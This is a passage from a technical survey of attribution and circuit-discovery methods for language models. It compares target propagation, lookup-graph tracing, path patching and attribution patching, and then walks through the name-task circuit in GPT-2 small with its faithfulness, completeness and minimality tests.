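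### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch and colleagues extend direct logit attribution to indirect effects by moving the target's unembedding direction $t$ backwards through the model. If a layer were a matrix $M$, then $t \cdot (Mx) = (M^{\top} t) \cdot x$, so the vector $M^{\top} t$ would play the role of the unembedding direction before that layer. The paper calls this vector the effective target. (It also describes the backward step as an inverse, but it is a transpose.)

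Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the effective target before a layer is the one after it plus two corrections:

$$t^{\text{mid}} = t^{\ell+1} + g_{\text{MLP}}(t^{\ell+1}), \qquad t^{\ell} = t^{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attn}}(t^{\text{mid}}) .$$

The corrections come from linearised versions of the MLP and attention layers. For a neuron in a gated MLP layer, let $r$ and $q$ be the input weights of the gate and the content term, $s = r \cdot \tilde x$ and $v = q \cdot \tilde x$ their values, $\phi$ the nonlinear function and $w$ the output vector. Leaving out normalisation, which the method also freezes, the neuron's correction is

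$$(w \cdot t)\left[\tfrac12\, \phi(s)\, q + \tfrac12\, \frac{\phi(s)}{s}\, v\, r\right].$$

The first term holds the gate fixed and the second holds the content fixed. (The paper's main text omits the factor $v$ from the formula, but its appendix includes it.) The dot product of this vector with $\tilde x$ is $(w \cdot t)\,\phi(s)\,v$, the neuron's full contribution, so the split is complete for MLP layers.

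For attention, half of the credit goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and the keys. The value path is exact when the attention pattern is held fixed, but the query and key paths use the Taylor rule, so they lose relevance. In the induction example, the key path would receive only a quarter of the 1.1 logits, or about 0.3, for a match that contributes 3.4.

Jantsch and colleagues tested the method against activation patching, which replaces a head's output and reruns the model. They used both methods to score all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 name-task prompts.

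| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Linear correlation of scores, all heads | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation, all heads | 0.39 |
| Overlap of the top 20 heads | 70% |
| Rank correlation, heads with a causal effect | 0.905 |
| Same sign, heads with a causal effect | 100% |

The rank correlation over all heads is low because about 900 of them have a negligible effect, and small errors can reorder them. The agreement among the remaining heads is strong evidence that the method can pick out heads worth testing. But the comparison doesn't include direct logit attribution, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from following indirect effects.

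Another test measured how well the method ranks input tokens. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens with zeros, which should lower the probability of the correct answer. They then zeroed the embeddings of all the other tokens instead, which should preserve that probability. The score, given here for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first.

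| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The advantage is largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. In reading comprehension, the answer usually depends on one short span, and plain attention weights do almost as well.

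The method is weaker on completeness. On 200 factual prompts, its conservation error was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the gradient alone. If the error is the gap between the summed shares and the target logit, as a fraction of that logit, assigning zero to every token would score 1, and an error of 0.73 would leave most of the logit unexplained. The paper describes the loss as small, at about 2.3% per layer, but over the 32 layers of a model like Llama-3.1-8B this adds up to 74%. The shares are more useful for ranking components than for measuring how much of the logit each one contributed.

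Jantsch and colleagues also admit that the method misses suppressive mechanisms, such as the heads that work against the correct name in the name task. They say this is because it explains logits and stops before the output softmax. If the target is the logit of "Mary", a head that makes "Mary" more probable only by lowering the logit of "John" gets no credit. Using the difference between the two logits as the target would capture that head, and a head that directly lowers the logit of "Mary" can receive a negative score with either target. The limitation is therefore most serious when a component suppresses many competing tokens that the target leaves out.

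The omission may have affected a test on the name task in which the researchers kept only the highest-ranked heads and neurons. When they restored a few of these, the probability of the correct name rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as they restored opposing components. Ranking heads by the size of their activations scored slightly better overall, 92.9 to 86.9.

The method's main practical advantage is speed. It scores every component with one forward and one backward pass, whereas patching needs a separate run for each component. On the reading comprehension data, the method took 129 seconds and patching took 5,371. However, it must store the activations of the whole forward pass, which limits its use on very long texts.

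### The lookup graph

*Every Component Is a Lookup* starts from the observation that attention heads and MLP layers both compute scores, turn them into weights with a nonlinear function and use those weights to sum vectors. The weights select source positions in a head and neurons in an MLP layer. If we hold these weights at their recorded values, the connections between components form a linear graph. The paper's algorithm, UNPACK, traces the logit backwards through this graph without gradients or further runs of the model.

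1. Start with each component's direct logit attribution, measured against the vocabulary average.
2. Divide a head's credit among its source positions, or an MLP layer's credit among its neurons, according to how much each one wrote in the relevant direction.
3. Divide each of these amounts among the earlier components that produced it. A neuron's credit goes to the components that contributed to its input. A source position's credit goes in equal thirds to the components behind the query, the key and the value.
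4. Repeat until all credit reaches the token embeddings.

The first time we apply step 2, the relevant direction is the unembedding direction. Deeper in the graph, it is the direction of the component's own output, so the later divisions do not depend on which token we are explaining.

Step 3 is unstable when large contributions cancel. If a score of 0.1 is the sum of 3 and −2.9, a credit of 1 becomes 30 and −29. To limit this, Chen and colleagues set a floor on the size of the divisor, equal to 0.8 times the sum of the contributions' absolute values. If the sum of the contributions is smaller than this in absolute value, they divide by the floor instead, keeping the sum's sign. For the ReLU neuron with inputs 3 and −2, the floor is 4, so a credit of 1 becomes 0.75 and −0.5, which add up to 0.25 instead of 1.

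Completeness and usefulness conflict here. In a test on 15 short prompts, the version without the floor ranked input tokens little better than chance, at 53%. With any floor between 0.2 and 2.0, the method passed on every prompt. The final token scores are percentages of the total positive credit, so readers cannot tell from them how much credit the floor removed.

The main input-flipping test used 300 sentences and GPT-2 small. It set token embeddings to zero one after another, once starting with the most relevant token and once with the least relevant, and recorded the probability of the model's original prediction. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall sooner when the most relevant tokens are zeroed first. The area between the two probability curves measures this difference.

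| Method | Area between curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

Information Flow Routes does almost as well as UNPACK, although it ignores the target and never gives negative scores. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether a method gets signs right. Information Flow Routes was also near or below random order in two of the three Llama tests above, so results from one model and type of text do not reliably hold for others.

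The choice of output value to explain can matter more than the propagation rule. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, an arbitrary offset that the output softmax removes. When Chen and colleagues started AttnLRP from the raw logit, only 6% of sentences had a positive area, because the method distributed the negative offset among the tokens. Starting from the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary gave the 99% in the table.

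To check the signs, Chen and colleagues used the second mention of the repeated name in the name task, which helps the model suppress that name. They measured the credit this mention receives for predicting the same name, as a percentage of the total positive credit. It was 7.3% with UNPACK, 2.1% with AttnLRP and 26.2% with CP-LRP. For a name that occurs only once, with nothing to suppress it, the figures were 23.9%, 54.5% and 73.9%. All three methods detect some suppression, but the amount varies widely between them, and Chen and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth to show which is right.

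The routes themselves can be compared with the results of interventions. Using interventions, Wang and colleagues had found that certain earlier heads influence the queries of the name-copying heads. Among attention heads above layer 0, UNPACK gave those earlier heads a median rank of 1 on the query branch and 10 on the key branch. It also recovered two other connections in the expected branches. This agreement is better evidence for the graph than the flipping test, because the interventions do not depend on UNPACK's rules for dividing credit.

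The agreement is only partial, since heads in layer 0 rank near the top whether or not the prompt contains the task. Chen and colleagues compare these heads to a bias term and could separate them from task-specific heads only by running matched prompts in which no name repeats. The rule for attention scores may contribute to the problem. If a component adds 10 to a head's score at every position, the softmax output does not change, but the rule still gives the component a large part of the key credit.

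### Splitting an MLP layer into pieces

Another approach gives each path through an MLP layer its own term and collects the interactions in a separate one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, write the output of an MLP layer that reads the stream $x$ and the attention output $a$ as

$$\text{mlp}(x + a) = \text{mlp}(x) + \text{mlp}(a) + \text{compensation} .$$

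They split $\text{mlp}(a)$ further by head, which requires a second compensation term. Each layer of GPT-2 small then consists of 29 pieces:

- the unchanged stream
- 12 head outputs
- the MLP layer applied to the stream alone
- the MLP layer applied to each of the 12 head outputs alone
- two compensation terms
- a bias term

The paper calls the 25 pieces from heads and MLP layers "memory circuits" because each reads from the model's fixed weights. A path is a chain of these pieces through successive layers.

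*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work, uses the same pieces to look for paths behind a general skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence. It first prunes the graph for each group of prompts, then keeps paths that often survive pruning on the original prompts but not on altered versions without the skill.

The decomposition is lossless, as both papers stress, because the compensation terms contain whatever the other pieces leave out. For the ReLU neuron, with B as the stream and A as a head, the pieces are 0 for the stream, 3 for the head and −2 for compensation. We could instead define the head's piece as $\text{mlp}(x + a) - \text{mlp}(x)$, which is 1 and needs no compensation. Both splits are exact, but the first attributes three times as much to the path from A through the neuron.

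The pieces also correspond to computations that the model never performs, since no neuron receives A's contribution alone. In these papers, each piece also normalises its own input, so a head's output is scaled up to full size even when it is tiny compared with the residual stream.

The same problem affects ablations. Chen, Zhu and colleagues always keep the compensation terms during pruning. If we delete A's piece from the neuron's output and keep the rest, −2 remains, which a ReLU neuron cannot output. If the neuron had not received A's contribution, it would have output 0.

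Their main evidence comes from ablating whole skills. When they removed all the paths of any one skill (325 to 622 paths), the original prediction survived on at most 8% of prompts, compared with 18% to 30% when they removed 500 random paths. This comparison does not show that the paths are specific to a skill, because removing one skill's paths also damaged predictions on prompts for all the others. In a more informative test, the researchers removed only the paths that another skill used and the tested skill did not, and the prediction survived on at least 81% of prompts. The selected paths therefore contain some information about which connections a prompt needs.

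These tests all use the same decomposition, so they cannot show that the pieces are separate mechanisms. The pruned graph reproduced the original model's top token, as the search required, but not its probabilities. The KL divergence between the two was about 10 even before skill paths were selected.

Independent evidence requires changing the neuron's input. In the ReLU example, removing A's contribution lowers the output by 1, as the alternative split predicts, not by 3. If both components had pushed the neuron in the same direction, with +3 and +2, the compensation term would be zero, and both splits would correctly predict a fall of 3. The larger the compensation term is relative to a path's piece, the more the path's apparent importance depends on the chosen split.

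## Measuring one path by intervention

Path patching tests a path by changing only the signal that travels along it. The model recomputes the nonlinear functions on the path, so the method doesn't require a rule for dividing their output among their inputs.

### Path patching in four runs

Wang and colleagues introduced the method to trace the name task backwards from the logits. It compares an original prompt with a contrasting one. Their contrasting prompts use the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name repeats. Measuring the path from one head (the sender) to a later point in the model (the receiver) takes four runs:

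1. Run the contrasting prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the original prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from run 1. Hold all other heads at their outputs from run 2, but recompute the MLP layers and normalisation. Save the value that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the saved one, and recompute everything after it.

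The path's effect is the fall in the logit difference from run 2 to run 4. Wang and colleagues averaged this fall over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. In that last case, run 4 only has to apply the last normalisation and the unembedding.

Unlike the path expansion, path patching can measure influence on an attention pattern. In the induction example, the previous-token head got no credit for helping the induction head attend to "ley". We can measure this effect by making the previous-token head the sender and the induction head's keys the receiver. If a different token precedes "ley" in the contrasting prompt, the match disappears and the logit falls by about 3.4.

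### The direct path and direct logit attribution

Suppose first that the sender's output goes straight to the final stream and no later component responds. Let $a$ be its output on the original prompt and $a'$ its output on the contrasting one. The earlier formula for deleting a component still applies, with $a - a'$ in place of the deleted output and $r = s/s'$ as the old divisor over the new one:

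$$\text{fall} = r\,\frac{u' \cdot (a - a')}{s} + (1 - r)\, z .$$

Setting $a' = 0$ and $s' = s$ gives the head's direct logit attribution. Path patching differs because it compares the head's output with its output on the contrasting prompt instead of with zero, and because it recomputes the scale.

In the four-component example, head A writes $(2, 0, 0, -2)$. Suppose it writes $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ on the contrasting prompt.

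| Measure | Baseline | Divisor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Zero | 2 (frozen) | 2 |
| Attribution minus contrasting output | Contrasting prompt | 2 (frozen) | 1 |
| Path patching | Contrasting prompt | 1.58 (recomputed) | 0.74 |

Path patching can also give a larger number than direct logit attribution. If the contrasting prompt swaps the two names and head A writes $(-2, 0, 0, 2)$ on that prompt, patching lowers the logit difference by 4, which is twice the attribution.

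Wang and colleagues' version adds a third difference, because run 3 recomputes the MLP layers between sender and receiver. Even a head in the last layer has one MLP layer after it. Ignoring normalisation, suppose the change in a head's output directly lowers the logit difference by 1.0, but later MLP layers restore 0.4. Path patching then measures a drop of 0.6, while the strictly direct effect is 1.0. A head that adds nothing directly to the correct name's logit can still have a large effect if it activates MLP neurons that do.

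We can also hold the MLP outputs at their original values in run 3 to isolate the strictly direct path. Both versions keep later heads frozen on the way to the final stream, so neither copy suppression nor backup heads can respond.

### Testing a set of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from one sender and receiver to any set of paths. To test a claim that certain paths account for a behaviour, a researcher gives those paths the original prompt and all others the contrasting prompt. If the claim is right, the output should barely change.

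The difficulty is that one component can lie on several paths. The solution is to give each path its own copy of the component. For two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ that add to the stream, the model computes

$$x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

Labelling each occurrence of the input separately gives

$$x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big).$$

Setting $x_3$ to the contrasting prompt and the other three inputs to the original prompt changes only the path through both layers. The layers can be nonlinear because we evaluate them instead of multiplying them out.

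Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In the strictest version of the account they tested, the induction heads' queries and values read token embeddings directly, and their keys depend only on a previous-token head. They measured the absolute change in loss on each token of ordinary web text. A score of 0% means the account is as inaccurate as claiming that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means the loss never changes.

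The strict account explained only 28.2%. Allowing first-layer heads to pass on information from the current position raised this to 48.6%, and also allowing matches on several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the heads also seemed to repeat earlier words regardless of what came before them, and adding the paths for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%. The strict account describes a real mechanism, but these heads do considerably more on ordinary text.

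Testing paths together can give different results from testing them separately. If a later component erases an earlier one's output, patching either path alone changes the result, but patching both with the same contrasting prompt does not, because the two contributions still cancel. A high score for a set of paths shows only that the set is sufficient. If five components contribute to a result and any three are enough to produce it, a set of three can score perfectly while omitting two that the model also uses.

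### The choice of contrasting prompt

The choice of contrasting prompts determines which information the experiment tests. A sender that writes the same vector on both prompts has no measured effect, even if it is important. For example, if the contrasting prompts in the name task also repeated a name, heads that detect repetition could look irrelevant.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", where the model usually continues with a larger number. They compared two contrasting inputs, one with a different number and one with random noise added. They gave the contrasting input to every path through one head at a time. They identified more heads with noise than with the number swap, including L5H6 and L6H1. The table shows the probability that the next token is a number, which is 88.1% in the unmodified model.

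| Patched head | Noise | Another number |
|---|---|---|
| L5H6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| L6H1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |

The researchers suggest that these two heads help recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Swapping in another number does not change that, so the swap tests which heads use the number's particular value. Giving the original number only to L9H1 and L8H8 recovered 72.8% of the behaviour by the paper's measure, and giving it to eight heads recovered 98.0%.

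Noise may also put the model in a state that no text produces, so some of the heads found this way could be artefacts. The contrasts are also not perfectly separated, since swapping the number at L5H6 still changed the output distribution slightly, with a KL divergence of 0.011 compared with 0.025 for noise.

Several contrasts can also separate kinds of information in the same heads. In the name task, the outputs of four heads steer the name-copying heads away from one name. These outputs might specify the name by the word itself ("John") or by its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues replaced them with outputs from sentences that changed one or both of these signals, recomputed all later layers, and measured the logit difference.

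| Repeated name in the contrasting sentence | Position unchanged | Position swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

They summarise the results as $2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$, where $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The formula gives too low a value in all six cases, and adding a constant of about 0.28 would improve it, but position clearly matters more than the word. A researcher who only substituted unrelated names would see a fall of 1.10 and might underestimate these heads, since inverting both signals gives a fall of 6.71.

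### Attribution patching

Patching every connection separately is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, or direct connections from one component to another, by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects from a gradient. If $M$ is the logit difference, the effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is approximately

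$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M .$$

This takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all components at once. The gradients can come from either prompt, and the choice can change the estimate.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges. For an edge from component $i$ to component $j$, with outputs $c_i$ and $c'_i$ on the two prompts, the score is

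$$(c'_i - c_i) \cdot \nabla_{\text{input of } j} M .$$

One backward pass is still enough. The input of $j$ is the sum of all earlier outputs, so every edge into $j$ has the same gradient.

For an edge from a head straight to the final stream, freezing the final scale makes the gradient $u'/s$. The predicted fall is then $u' \cdot (a - a')/s$, which is the head's direct logit attribution relative to the contrasting prompt. An ordinary gradient also passes through the normalisation. For head A in the example above, the predicted fall is 0.5 with the ordinary gradient and 1 with the scale frozen. The actual fall is 0.74.

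Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average over several blends of the two prompts. If $e$ and $e'$ are their token embeddings, the score becomes

$$(c'_i - c_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{input of } j} M\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big).$$

This method is called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The experiments used $m = 5$ steps, which requires five gradient computations instead of one. More steps would not make the score converge to the exact effect of patching the edge, because the blends gradually change the whole input, whereas patching changes only one edge.

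### Where the estimate fails

The gradient can be zero even when patching has a large effect. Researchers often measure that effect by the KL divergence between the patched and original output distributions. This divergence is never negative and is zero before patching, so it is at a minimum in the original run and its gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues' blended prompts also avoid the problem.

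*AtP* (2024) identifies two other causes of missed components. One is saturated attention, which is why the gradient accounted for only 1.1 of the 3.4 logits in the induction example. Taking the gradient on the contrasting prompt, where all attention scores are equal, raises the estimate only to 1.8. The proposed remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly when patching queries or keys and use the gradient only for the computation after it, which gives the full 3.4 in this example.

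The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference directly, and the gradient predicts that later layers will subtract 2.0 in response. The estimated effect is then zero, but if the later layers subtract only 1.2, the true effect is 0.8. To find such heads, the method randomly drops parts of the gradient during the backward pass, so the positive and negative terms do not always cancel.

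Syed and colleagues compared estimates with exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.53. They took this slope to mean that the method overestimates effects by a factor of two. But the low slope mostly reflects the weak correlation, because with these two figures the estimates and the exact effects must have about the same spread. The clear overestimates they examined came from edges that start at the embeddings.

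### The source of the error

Normalisation was an obvious possible cause of attribution patching's errors, because its gradient is zero for any change that only lengthens or shortens the residual stream vector. Baroni and colleagues tested this on their fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small with and without LayerNorm. They used 480 name-task prompts and patched the residual stream before each layer, one position at a time. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors of attribution patching across positions and compared the two models.

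The average improvement across layers was −0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the errors were slightly larger without LayerNorm. Since the direct path in that model is exactly linear, the remaining error must come from attention and the MLP layers, whose contributions the test does not separate. The test covers one task and large changes to the whole stream, and fine-tuning may have changed how the other nonlinear functions behave.

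Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, approached the question through the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a change $\delta = a' - a$,

$$\text{error} = \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the patched activation. These derivatives depend on the whole network after that activation. Zhang and Wang found them to be 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of a patched neuron's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond, which is consistent with the LayerNorm result.

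They then added the second-order term to the estimate, either once or in five smaller steps. The next table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, for the five components with the largest exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
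| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | |

The correction works well on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama but removes little of the error on factual prompts. In these tests, integrated gradients follow the patched activation itself, so with enough steps they should match the exact effect. But on Gemma-2-2B, two different numerical methods give nearly the same error, about 41%. This suggests that more steps would not help, and that the estimate and the exact patch may measure slightly different things in that model.

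In GPT-2 small, exact patching ranks head L4H11 seventh on the name task, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th.

A second-order term that is large relative to the original estimate can also serve as a warning that the estimate is inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the warnings were false alarms. Both the warning and the correction require at least one extra backward pass for each component. An exact patch needs one forward pass and has no approximation error, so it is the simpler way to check a head whose estimate is in doubt.

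### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

Inaccurate scores can still identify useful edges. Syed and colleagues compared their gradient scores with ACDC, an automated procedure that removes edges one at a time and checks each by exact patching. On two of three tasks, the gradient scores were better at recovering the edges of circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, but those circuits may be incomplete or wrong.

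Hanna and colleagues instead checked whether the selected edges can do the task. They ran GPT-2 small with the original prompt on those edges and the contrasting prompt on all others. If $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's scores on the original and contrasting prompts, and $q$ is the score with only the selected edges intact, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{q - b'}{b - b'} .$$

Integrated gradients matched or improved on the single gradient in all six tasks when both used the task's own metric. The difference was largest for tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where the model must follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". Edges chosen with a single gradient failed completely on this task until the selection reached 1,000 edges. The other methods scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer highly, and the task depends on that edge. On the name task, both gradient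 methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

Integrated gradients agreed more closely with exact patching than the single gradient did on the highest-ranked edges, fewer than about 50 of them, where mistakes do the most damage. Across all edges, the single gradient reproduced the exact ranking better, so the improvement did not come from consistently smaller errors. Zhang and Wang found a similar split between finding faithful sets of edges and estimating individual effects accurately. GIM, a gradient method designed to find faithful sets, estimated the effects of individual components less accurately than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

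High faithfulness can also be misleading. One task asks the model to name a word's category, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". Integrated gradients based on KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while circuits chosen by exact patching scores did not perform as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the method may have reached full faithfulness by leaving out heads that work against the correct answer in the full model.

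## Using attribution to find and test a circuit

Scores for components and edges show where to look, but a researcher still has to work out what the selected components do together. Wang and colleagues did this for the name task in GPT-2 small. A circuit, in their sense, is a part of the model's network of components that carries out a particular behaviour. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", their circuit works as follows:

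1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Rule out the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

The researchers uncovered these steps in reverse order, starting from the logits.

### The heads that write the answer

The first step was to patch the direct path from each head to the logits at the final token, "to". Only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads favour the correct name. Patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it, so these heads work against the correct name.

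Direct logit attribution suits this step too, but a large contribution doesn't show how a head produces "Mary". Wang and colleagues suspected that the three favourable heads copy whichever name they attend to. On average, these heads place 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Over 500 samples, a head's attention to a name had a correlation above 0.81 with the projection of its output onto that name's unembedding direction. These projections omit the final normalisation, but approximate corrections for it gave similar results.

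A further test used the OV weights to separate what the heads copy from where they attend. The researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and calculated what each head would write if it attended only there. For all three heads, that name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call these three heads name mover heads.

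The two opposing heads also attend to names. They pass the same test in 98% of samples when the sign of their OV weights is reversed, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and guessed that they limit the loss when the model is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later described L10H7 as a copy suppression head.

### The heads that steer the name movers

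The copying test does not explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". As with the induction head, direct logit attribution attributes to each name mover its whole contribution, including the part that depends on earlier heads directing its attention.

To find those earlier heads, Wang and colleagues patched paths into the name movers' queries. They left out the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, before either name has occurred twice. Four heads had a large effect: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. At the final position, these heads place an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". Patching all four paths together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues call these four heads "S-inhibition heads", where S stands for the subject, "John". The experiments with swapped names showed that these heads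 mainly signal where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it is.

Direct logit attribution can rank an S-inhibition head low even when the task depends on it, because the vector the head writes can steer a query away from a position without favouring either name's logit. These heads may still have some direct effect, since they were among the heads that directly raised the logit difference after the researchers ablated the name movers.

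### The heads at earlier positions

The S-inhibition heads read from the second "John", so other heads must already have written the location of the first "John" there. Patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. L0H1 and L3H0, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. L5H5 and L6H9 are induction heads, which attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Patching the induction heads' keys identified two previous-token heads, L2H2 and L4H11, that help them find this token.

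Direct logit attribution gives these heads no credit for this work, because they write at "John" and "went" and not at "to".

To check that the induction and duplicate token heads supply the location, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the names had swapped positions. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as making the same change to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads' output therefore serves as a pointer to a position here, whereas induction heads usually copy a token to the prediction. They did not work out how the model computes this pointer.

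| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | Locate the first "John" |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | Locate the first "John" through "went" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | "to" | Steer name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
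| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | "to" | Lower the logits of names |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | "to" | Replace missing name movers |

The table lists 26 heads, though another version of the paper gives 28. L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 have less regular attention patterns than the other heads in their classes, and are included in the circuit because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys.

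Attribution in the normal run would have given little reason to include any of the backup heads, which the researchers found only after an ablation. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by just 5%. They then repeated the search for heads that directly affect the logits and kept eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a selection they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

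### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average and measuring the mean logit difference again. The averages came from sentences with three unrelated names. An earlier attempt used averages over the task's own prompts, which always repeat a name, so ablating the induction and duplicate token heads appeared to do little.

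Let $F(M)$ be the mean logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit. The researchers measured faithfulness as $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which was 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's mean logit difference of 3.56. (The appendix on minimality implies a lower value for the intact circuit, 2.62, or 74%.) Because the measure compares averages, it can miss errors on individual prompts. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 2 and 5, and the circuit's are 5 and 2, the measured gap is zero.

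Faithfulness alone is weak evidence for a circuit, as a simpler version with 13 of the 26 heads shows. It leaves out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the three irregular heads. Its gap is only 0.1, so by this measure it reproduces the model better than the full circuit does.

Completeness tests whether a circuit has left out components that the model also uses. For circuits, the term has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total. It requires

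$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, where $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ are the circuit and the model without those heads. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one. The circuit is faithful, but removing the included copy disables the circuit while the model carries on with the other.

The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or entire classes of heads, while the 13-head circuit did not. Both failed a harder test, in which the researchers added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the gap. For the 26-head circuit, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One such set contains L2H2, L5H5, L5H8, L9H6 and L9H9, from three different classes. The researchers could not say what these sets reveal about the missing parts.

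Minimality tests whether each head $v$ in the circuit is needed. It requires some set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set is necessary because removing a head that has backups may otherwise change nothing. Once the other three S-inhibition heads are gone, for example, removing L8H10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head in the circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but some only just did. Removing the backup head L11H9 lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41.

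The absolute value in this formula makes the test easier to pass, because a head can pass even when the circuit does better without it. The name mover L9H6 passes this way. With L9H9 and L10H0 already removed, removing L9H6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. The circuit rules out a name by detecting repetition, so a second mention of the correct name should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of prompts on which the model scored the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second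 "Mary" on these prompts, which the circuit analysis does not cover.

### The MLP layers and later reservations

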